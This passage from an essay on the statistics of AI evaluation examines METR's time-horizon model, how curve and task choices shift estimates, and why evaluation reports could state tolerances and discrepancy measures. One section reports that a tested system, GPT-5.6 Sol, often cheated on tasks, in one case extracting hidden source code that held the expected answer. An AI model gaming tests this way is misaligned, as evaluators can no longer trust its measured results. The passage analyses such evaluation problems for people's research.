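where t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers it estimates separately for each system. This is the item response formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. But METR does not estimate difficulty from the AI systems' results, as an ordinary item response model would, and the slope β belongs to the AI system instead of the task.

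When t equals h, the formula gives σ(0), or 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p follows from setting P(success) to p and solving for t:

β log(h / t) = log(p / (1 − p)), so t = h × ((1 − p) / p)^(1/β)

For 80% success, (1 − p)/p is 1/4. METR estimated h at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and a slope of about 0.6 matches its other results. The 80% horizon is then 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. The curve therefore predicts 50% success on tasks that take a person 12 hours and 80% success on tasks that take about 70 minutes.

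METR chooses the h and β that make the results most probable, after dividing each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four. To calculate an interval, METR uses a bootstrap that draws families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve to each new sample. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval allows for luck in which tasks METR included, but not for errors in the type of curve or the task lengths, because these are the same in every repetition.

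The formula assigns the same chance of success to all tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that this is far from true. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption that results are independent "certainly wrong", but point out that the success curve may still be right. They define the horizon without the logistic formula. For a given population of tasks, the curve is the average success rate on tasks of each length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which that average falls to 50%. So, unlike an ability in an ordinary item response model, a horizon can have a true value even if the logistic formula is false. But this definition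 requires a defined population of tasks, and METR had no rigid selection criteria when it enlarged its task set. METR accepts that the new set measures a slightly different quantity.

### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that take a person only seconds or minutes, and the logistic curve gives these failures too little probability. If the curve predicts a 99.9% chance of success, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, as much as ten results that each had a 50% chance. Fitting can reduce this penalty with a smaller β, which makes the curve shallower. A shallower curve drops to 80% at shorter tasks but reaches 50% at longer ones.

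METR tested the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. This gave the system a strictly better record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The table shows curves with approximately the slopes needed to reproduce those figures.

| Task length | Real results (h = 12 hours, β ≈ 0.6) | No failures under 15 minutes (h = 9 hours, β ≈ 0.95) |
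|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The curves nearly agree at four hours and differ by 13 points at 30 hours, although the system's results on long tasks are the same in both cases. Of the systems METR tried this on, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially shorter 50% horizon afterwards, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task set.

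A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect until 3 March 2026. The software used regularization, subtracting a penalty that grew with β² from the log-likelihood, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak systems, which fail most of the tasks, and lengthen those of strong systems, which pass most of them. Correcting the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

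In its March 2026 note, METR also fits the results in eleven other ways. One gives every AI system the same slope. Another multiplies the predicted success rates by 0.995 to cap them at 99.5%. Others use S-shaped curves with thicker tails, or draw a smooth line through the results without any formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. Most lowered the 50% horizon and many raised the 80% horizon.

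METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to an AI system's results on the other families, and predicting the system's results on the one left out. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both of METR's measures, though METR's official curve and several others had only slightly higher error. Nguyen and Fithian also found that the shared-slope curve did best, beating the official curve on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, METR's figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, compared with the official 12 hours. No task in the set is longer than 30 hours, so METR's comparison can't show which curve is best for longer tasks.

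### Which tasks, and how long do they really take?

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a developer could have trained an AI system on them. Removing the public tasks changed most systems' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it reduced Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

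Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the system had memorised RE-Bench. METR thinks the system is simply good at this type of optimisation problem. Both horizons may therefore be accurate for their own sets of tasks, and an evaluator who wants a general figure for software work has no obvious reason to prefer either.

The lengths of the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. These errors probably inflate the longest time horizons, because the tasks that look longest tend to be ones whose length METR overestimated. An AI system that solves tasks estimated at 20 hours may be solving 10-hour tasks.

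METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating to no noise. The adjustment reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR regards the figure as very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Still, the adjustment brought the horizons from different curves closer together, with four curves giving horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes.

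With the noise adjustment and only private tasks, the same four curves gave horizons of 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes. METR says reasonable choices generally stay within its bootstrap interval. Taken one at a time they do, but this combination is at the interval's lower edge.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of the statistical choices, since it often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. For example, when METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

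### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results modeled each task's difficulty as depending partly on its length and partly on a random component. It estimated that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for AI systems as an average task 4.7 times as long, so some ten-minute tasks are as hard as the average 47-minute task. At two standard deviations the factor was about 22, so a few ten-minute tasks are as hard as an average task that takes over three and a half hours.

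The Bayesian reanalysis kept METR's assumption that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve shared by 26 AI systems. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises in a nearly straight line elsewhere. Progressing from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for an AI system than progressing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates also predicted held-out results better overall than the version with a straight line and a shared slope. This is stronger evidence than the Bayesian reanalysis had for the straight line, which had looked decent on a plot.

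### Is the model adequate for the long-run trend?

An error in METR's time horizons affects the trend only if it changes as AI systems improve. If every horizon is twice as long as it should be, the trend line moves up but the doubling time stays the same. Even a changing error has a limited effect over a long period. METR's estimated doubling time of 196 days implies about 11 doublings from 2019 to 2025. If the earliest horizons were right and the latest were twice as long as they should be, there would have been about 10 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 215 days.

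Most checks support the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28% to 47%, because a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. ErnestScribbler could not test with the public data whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the real growth would be faster than the chart shows.

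The recent trend depends more on which tasks are used. For AI systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days with the old task set and 131 days with the new one. For those released since 2024, it was 109 and 89 days. METR's evaluation model is therefore adequate for showing that horizons have been doubling in months rather than years, but not for estimating the recent doubling time to within 10%.

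The growth is also not built into the evaluation model. Nguyen and Fithian, who do not dispute the exponential trend, point out that release dates are not used to fit the curves. But the trend is measured in human time, and equal multiples of human time are not equal gains in capability. Horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much of that increase was in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

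### Is it adequate for the level of one frontier system?

To estimate the strongest system's time horizon, the fitted curve must be close to real success rates on the longest tasks, where METR has the least data. Suppose a developer has promised to tighten its security once a system's 50% horizon exceeds some limit. If the limit is four hours, all the estimates for Opus 4.6 lead to the same decision, so their errors do no harm. If the limit is eight hours, the developer must act under METR's official figure but not under its noise-adjusted figure.

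Thomas Kwa, who helped create the time horizon measure, discusses its imprecision in a list of its limitations for METR. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to over 20, he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between AI systems are a bit more precise, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all their scores together. Even so, he sees little sense in asking whether a new system is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

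In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of those. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR can put an upper limit on an AI system's ability only if the system fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. More attempts at the same tasks would not help much. With ten tasks of about 30 hours each, the standard error would be around 15 percentage points, too large to separate the two curves in the table above, which predict 24% and 37%.

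A month later, the scoring rule mattered as much as the curve. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public system it had tested with the same standard software. In one case, the system extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
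|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Each rule measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the system succeeds within the rules, but underestimates what it could have done if it had tried those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the system with solutions it didn't produce. Discarding the attempts would be fair if the system cheated on tasks at random, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

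METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion could be right even though the time horizon is unusable for this system, but its reliability depends on that other evidence.

METR has since extended its tests. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The updated chart includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks can supply the missing upper limit, but it is harder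 to find people who will complete them under timed conditions.

### Is it adequate for 80% reliability?

The 80% horizon depends on the upper part of the curve, but METR uses the same two parameters, h and β, to fit success on tasks of every length. Kwa notes that an AI system's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the system gets better at the long tasks it usually fails, because the extra successes make the whole curve shallower.

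People also disagree about what "80% success" means, and the Bayesian reanalysis distinguished two definitions. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which a task of average difficulty has an 80% chance of success. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which a randomly chosen task has that chance. Suppose three tasks of the same length have chances of 97%, 80% and 31%. That length meets the typical standard because the middle task is at 80%, but it falls short of the marginal standard because the average chance is 69%. An easier task's chance can be at most 20 points above the middle one's, while a harder task's can be up to 80 points below. At 50% the differences above and below balance, so the two definitions agree.

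For the newest system in the reanalysis, the typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal horizon about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. The reanalysis at first described METR's method as computing roughly the typical horizon. METR's researchers replied that the method computes something closer to the marginal horizon, because it fits the curve to all attempts at tasks of each length, including the unusually hard tasks. The reanalyst conceded that the description was wrong.

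Both sides agreed that the marginal definition is the one to use, which makes sense for anyone who wants to know how often an AI system will complete the tasks they give it, but they disagreed about the number. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model and got marginal 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected the 5-minute figure was too low because the reanalysis included tasks whose lengths were only estimates. An error in a task's length can make the task look unusually hard or easy for its length, which exaggerates the spread in difficulty.

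Deciding which tasks to hand over to an AI system requires accurate predictions of its success on the shorter tasks it usually passes, including the unusually hard ones. Alternative curves can double METR's 80% horizon, and a different treatment of difficulty can cut it to about an eighth. METR's figure may be useful for tracking progress at a higher success rate, but it is inadequate for this decision. Some work needs a success rate of 98% or more, and Kwa thinks that nobody can measure a 99% horizon with the current tasks. That would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could exceed 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

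### Is it adequate for forecasts?

A forecast depends on the shape of future growth, and a curve with the wrong shape can still fit past data well. The Bayesian reanalysis fitted four growth curves to AI systems' abilities over time. In one, ability rose in a straight line, which makes horizons grow exponentially. Two others, a quadratic and a power law, allowed ability to accelerate, and the fourth levelled off. All four had the same average squared error (0.067) and nearly the same score for predicting held-out results. But their forecasts differed greatly, and under the curve that levelled off, horizons almost never reached one month.

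One of METR's researchers objected that the reanalysis had left out the earliest systems, from 2019 onwards, and expected some of the curves to fit them badly. When the reanalyst added the earlier data, the four scores were still close, although all the curves fitted a visible bend in the trend poorly. METR prefers an exponential trend, which fitted its original data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. It rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. That is a reasonable argument about the past, but a curve that levels off also looks exponential in its early stages.

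The choice between typical and marginal success greatly changes the estimate of today's horizon but has less effect on forecasts, because both trends have the same slope. In one scenario with accelerating growth, the expected date of a 125-year horizon at 80% success was June 2030 under the typical definition and April 2031 under the marginal one. The rate of acceleration affects forecasts much more. Kwa mentions a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which one assumption about acceleration can move the date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

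Short-term forecasts can fail too. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and she had added a few in case growth was speeding up. Within two months, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, more than twice the previous record, and she called her forecast much too conservative. Lee, however, thought the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artifact because the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide.

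METR's tasks also differ from the real jobs in which many people want to forecast AI performance. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that people can therefore learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample of people. The sampling problem affects the levels of the time horizons more than their trend, unless the bias differs between short and long tasks. His first objection is harder to answer, because no choice of curve can correct for kinds of work that the tasks leave out. METR later found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an AI system to use a computer by looking at the screen.

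Data from real research work now allow a rough check of METR's estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Their 50% horizon on this work was therefore probably no more than about three hours. In June, METR had calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, even when it counted cheating as failure. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI systems can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing. The success rates in OpenAI's data rose quickly, though, from 23% and 13% in March.

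OpenAI's tasks were also hard for reasons other than length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished AI systems. Similarly, METR's November update found that AI systems continued to improve rapidly on tasks with checkable answers, but when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

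## Should evaluation reports state tolerances and discrepancy measures?

An evaluation report should state tolerances and discrepancy measures if someone will rely on it to make a decision. Under recent guidance, evaluators should explain their purpose, assumptions and uncertainty, but it is not yet standard for them to state how wrong the evaluation model could be and still serve that purpose.

### What current guidance asks for

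NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests, from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST released it as an initial public draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to the agency's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, discusses the draft's reporting practices, which cover statistical analysis and uncertainty, sharing detailed results, and qualifying claims. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for prompt format or the task environment, either of which can shift results systematically. Such shifts are a form of discrepancy, but the Princeton researchers mention no practice that sets a limit on them.

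NIST's summary of AI 800-3, the report that compared mixed models with simple averages, recommends that evaluators adopt an explicit evaluation model and disclose the related assumptions. It gives no figure for how badly specified a model can be before its intervals become unreliable.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is guidance for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. It tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before they start, to define what they are measuring, and to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, which is where a reader would need a tolerance. It does note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity,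 meaning that test results carry over to real conditions. An evaluator can hardly demonstrate this without stating how closely test results have to match results in real conditions.

Jo and Wilson ask for the most detail about assumptions. Their Evaluation Card has four parts:

1. What should a higher score mean?
2. Do the tasks have a structure, such as a set of separate skills?
3. Which sources of variation did the evaluator average over, and which did they hold fixed?
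4. Do the conclusions stay the same under other plausible theories of capability, and if not, why?

The fourth part of the card comes closest to a discrepancy measure, because evaluators have to report where their models disagree. But the card has no place for evaluators to state how much disagreement is too much. Jo and Wilson's two skill-based models gave markedly different scores for social reasoning, and a developer who read that on a card would still have to decide whether the difference mattered.

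Other proposals focus on how researchers set up the AI system. One is VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist in Gringras and Salahshoor's *Frontier Lag* (2026).

METR's recent reports already contain much of what a fuller statement would need, including a table of sources of uncertainty, results under other curves and a warning about the longest time horizons. Readers still have to work out for themselves how large an error would change their decision.

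### What a tolerance adds to an error bar

DualChem is a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with NIST. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best AI systems answered about 67% correctly. A textbook 95% interval for that score is about plus or minus four percentage points. Scale also wanted to know how much an AI system could help a novice produce something harmful. The interval does not cover the error in using answers to written questions to estimate that help.

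If an evaluator has good reason to think that the discrepancy is no larger than some number b, they can add it to the margin for sampling error, m:

wider interval = estimate ± (m + b)

This interval contains the target quantity at least 95% of the time, provided that b is an upper limit and m is correct. If b is 10 points, the interval around 67% runs from about 53% to 81%. With 6,000 questions instead of 600, it would still run from about 56% to 78%, because more questions reduce only m.

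Stating a tolerance also lets readers check whether a model is adequate. In the earlier example, an evaluation model overestimated success by 3 points on average and by 60 points on tasks that involved deleting files. Without a stated tolerance, two evaluators could agree on those errors and still disagree about whether the model is adequate.

The evaluator should choose the discrepancy measure and the tolerance before seeing the results. Suppose an inadequate model has a 10% chance of passing on each of five reasonable measures. If the five results are independent, an evaluator who tries all the measures and reports the most favourable has a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of wrongly passing the model, compared with 10% for an evaluator who commits to one measure in advance.

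### Are tolerances arbitrary?

Some tolerances, such as the RMSEA cut-offs, stay the same whatever the evaluation is for. But evaluators can often derive a tolerance from a decision, as with the company that could accept a 5-point overestimate when each failed task cost it $9.

The team that modelled the Rhine delta did something similar without quantifying the harm from errors. *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment* (Lusk and Elliott, 2022) describes how the team worked with stakeholders to establish how accurate the model had to be for ranking water policies. The team needed to run many simulations quickly, so it accepted errors that were too small to matter to the decision.

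Setting the limit usually still requires some judgment. If one expert thinks it should be 4 points and another thinks 6, there may be no fact that settles it. The evaluator can then report whether the conclusion is the same at both limits. Anyone who calls a model good enough has already applied some limit, even if the report doesn't state it, and readers cannot question a limit they don't know about.

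### Readers with different purposes

An evaluator doesn't know what all the readers of a public report will use it for. Wallis makes this objection to judging data by adequacy for purpose. Philosophers had a similar argument in the 1950s, when Richard Rudner claimed that how sure scientists must be before they accept a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A manufacturer should demand more evidence if the buckles are for seat belts than if they are for trouser belts.

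Richard Jeffrey objected that a single decision to accept or reject a hypothesis cannot suit everyone who might act on it. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child against polio and a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey face different risks, so a scientist who followed Rudner might have to both accept and reject the same hypothesis about the vaccine.

Lusk and Elliott answer Jeffrey by including the purpose in the hypothesis. "The hypothesis that these buckles are sound is adequate for making trouser belts" and "it is adequate for making seat belts" are different claims, so one can be true while the other is false. Similarly, the Princeton researchers note that an AI agent with 90% accuracy may be adequate for assisting a person who checks its work but not for working alone.

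An evaluator should report the discrepancy separately from the tolerance, because the tolerance applies to the evaluator's own purpose. Readers with a different purpose can compare the discrepancy with their own tolerance, as long as the report gives the discrepancy in units they understand and breaks it down by kind of task.

Some readers need very little information about tolerances and discrepancy measures. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are just engineering tools for comparing versions quickly. They accept that use but point out that people often reuse the scores for other claims without rechecking the assumptions. For a benchmark meant only as an engineering tool, one sentence saying that the scores are only for comparing successive versions might be enough.

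### False precision and gaming

A discrepancy reported as "4 points" may look more exact than it is, because it is also an estimate. Suppose an evaluation model predicts a success rate of 90%, and the AI system passes 344 of 400 fresh tasks, or 86%. The estimated discrepancy is 4 points, but its 90% interval runs from about 1 to 7 points, so an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points would be inconclusive. Reporting the interval and the test result mostly solves this problem.

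Gaming is harder to prevent. A developer could choose a generous tolerance, measure only the average gap to hide an embarrassing gap on some kinds of task, or train the AI system on the tasks used for the check. An independent body could fix the tolerance and the measure in advance, and keeping the tasks private makes it harder to train on them. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that AI systems "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that DualChem's data is held out for this reason. These steps won't stop a determined developer, but critics can object to a generous tolerance if the report states it.

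### When nobody can run the tasks

The most serious difficulty is that evaluators sometimes cannot measure the discrepancy, because the tasks are too dangerous to run or do not exist yet. They can still state how large a discrepancy would matter.

In the earlier example of dangerous tasks, the developer would add safeguards at a success rate of 20%, and the evaluation model predicted 8% for system B. The model could therefore underestimate B's rate by almost 12 points without changing the decision. Halving the assumed discrimination of the dangerous tasks raises B's predicted rate by 15 points, to 23%. If the evaluator has no good reason to rule out the lower discrimination, they should report that B has not been shown to be below the threshold. They can reach that conclusion without running any dangerous tasks.

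The reverse inference is much weaker. If every alternative model had kept B below 20%, the evaluator would know only that those models agreed, and another might not. Other kinds of evidence can help. Where a benchmark is only conceptually related to the thing of interest, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to draw on use cases, subject experts and threat models, which describe how someone might cause harm. A report can describe such evidence, but turning it into a discrepancy of, say, 6 points would be false precision. The honest entry is "Discrepancy: not measured", because an error bar would not show that the discrepancy is unknown.

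### Is it worth the cost?

Writing down a purpose and a tolerance takes little effort, and calculating the sampling error is now easy too. Arawjo's evalstats package can mark which AI systems are statistically tied, using a spreadsheet of results and about four lines of code. Measuring a discrepancy is more expensive because it requires new information, such as fresh tasks or human grades, and many outside evaluators have small budgets.

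Cost and speed can be part of the purpose. Lusk and Elliott discuss a faster method of assessing toxic chemicals that California tried. It made slightly more errors in both directions than the standard method, but the standard method was so slow that many toxic chemicals stayed on the market while awaiting assessment. The faster method could therefore protect people better. A rough evaluation that finishes before an AI system's release may likewise be more useful than an accurate one that finishes three months later. A stated tolerance would show how much error is acceptable.

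Many reports omit facts that their authors already know, and the effort of reporting them does not explain why. Gringras and Salahshoor audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the date of the evaluation, and only 21.2% of those on reasoning systems said whether reasoning was switched on. If researchers leave out the date, many will also leave out a tolerance unless someone requires it. Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to enforce their checklist and funders to make grants conditional on disclosure.

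It would make sense to require a measured discrepancy only where mistakes would have serious consequences, and a sentence stating the model's purpose everywhere else. Official guidance is still developing. In November 2026, NIST asked for comments on another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

### Who should set the tolerance?

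An evaluator can miss a dangerous capability or report one that isn't there, and the two errors rarely cost the same. Suppose that leaving out safeguards costs M if the AI system is dangerous, and that adding them costs F if it is not. If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, and safeguards would prevent the harm, adding them has the lower expected cost when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (M + F)

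A developer who thinks a missed danger is three times as bad as unnecessary safeguards will add safeguards when the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds 25%. A regulator who thinks it is 19 times as bad will want them when the probability exceeds 5%. If the estimated probability is 10%, the two will disagree about whether to add safeguards even though they agree about the evidence. The regulator should also tolerate less error in the evaluation model, at least when the error makes a system look safer than it is.

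The philosopher Heather Douglas found the same problem in studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. Scientists have to choose a significance level, and a stricter one produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Missed effects lead to weak regulation, which harms health, while false alarms impose unnecessary costs on industry. Douglas argues that the choice should depend on how people value those outcomes. Defenders of the *value-free ideal* hold that scientists should assess a hypothesis using only considerations that bear on its truth. One of them, Gregor Betz, thinks this protects democratic institutions and personal autonomy, since scientists would otherwise build their own values into results the public relies on.

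Lusk and Elliott suggest a way to partly satisfy both sides. Values help determine the purpose and what it takes to achieve it. Whether a model is adequate for that purpose is then a factual question, which scientists can try to answer on the evidence alone. Lusk and Elliott expect critics to reply that scientists must still decide how much evidence is enough to call a model adequate, which again depends on the consequences of being wrong. They tentatively answer that the purpose can also specify how likely success has to be.

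For AI evaluations, this suggests that the people who answer for the consequences should set the tolerance and the required confidence, and evaluators should report whether the statistical model meets them. When the danger is to the public, a developer should not set the tolerance alone, because it pays for delays and safeguards but bears only part of the harm. Similarly, before aircraft systems enter service, they must meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of failure. Evaluators still need to help set the requirements, because a regulator might otherwise demand more precision than any available test can deliver. A developer's wish to release a system, however strong its reasons, is not evidence that the discrepancy is small.

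### An illustrative statement

The developer, AI system and results in the example statement below are imaginary. The developer releases new versions too often to run long hacking tasks on each one, so its evaluator uses short tasks to predict how each version would do on the long ones.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether a new version needs a full expert test before release. A version needs safeguards if it would succeed on at least 20% of any of three kinds of long task. The developer orders the full test for a kind if the predicted rate, including its margin for sampling error, reaches 15%. |
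| Target quantity | The success rate for each kind (web, network and reverse engineering), with one attempt per task and standard tools, over a fixed bank of tasks that take an expert one to eight hours. |
| Evaluation model | An item response model with a single ability, which the evaluator estimates from repeated attempts at 300 short tasks. The margin for sampling error is under one point. |
| Discrepancy measure | Actual minus predicted success rate, separately for each kind of task. |
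| Tolerance | The model may underestimate by up to 5 points and overestimate by up to 15. The whole 90% interval must lie within these limits. An outside safety board set them before the check. |
| Check | The previous version attempted 400 long tasks of each kind, which the evaluator drew at random from the bank. |
| Conclusion | The model is adequate for web and network tasks. Nobody has shown that it is adequate for reverse engineering, so the new version needs the full test for that kind. |
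| Not adequate for | Tasks longer than eight hours; versions that the developer has since trained on hacking tasks; comparisons with other developers' systems, which use different tools. |

The results behind the conclusion are as follows.

| | Web | Network | Reverse engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, predicted | 11% | 9% | 8% |
| Previous version, actual | 12% | 11% | 12% |
| Underestimate, in points (90% interval) | 1 (−1.7 to 3.7) | 2 (−0.6 to 4.6) | 4 (1.3 to 6.7) |
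| New version, predicted | 13% | 11% | 14% |
| New version, with a separate ability for each kind | 12% | 12% | 17% |
| New version, with a thicker-tailed curve | 14% | 13% | 16% |

A report with only an ordinary error bar would have put the new version at 14% on reverse engineering, with a margin of less than one point. Because that is below 15%, the developer would have skipped the full test. But the check could not rule out an underestimate of 6.7 points, which would make the real rate 20.7%, and both alternative models predict more than 15%.

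Readers with a stricter limit can use the same figures. For example, a regulator who wanted safeguards at 15% instead of 20% would add the largest plausible underestimates to the predictions for web and network tasks. The results, 16.7% and 15.6%, both exceed 15%, so the regulator would ask for the full test on all three kinds of task.
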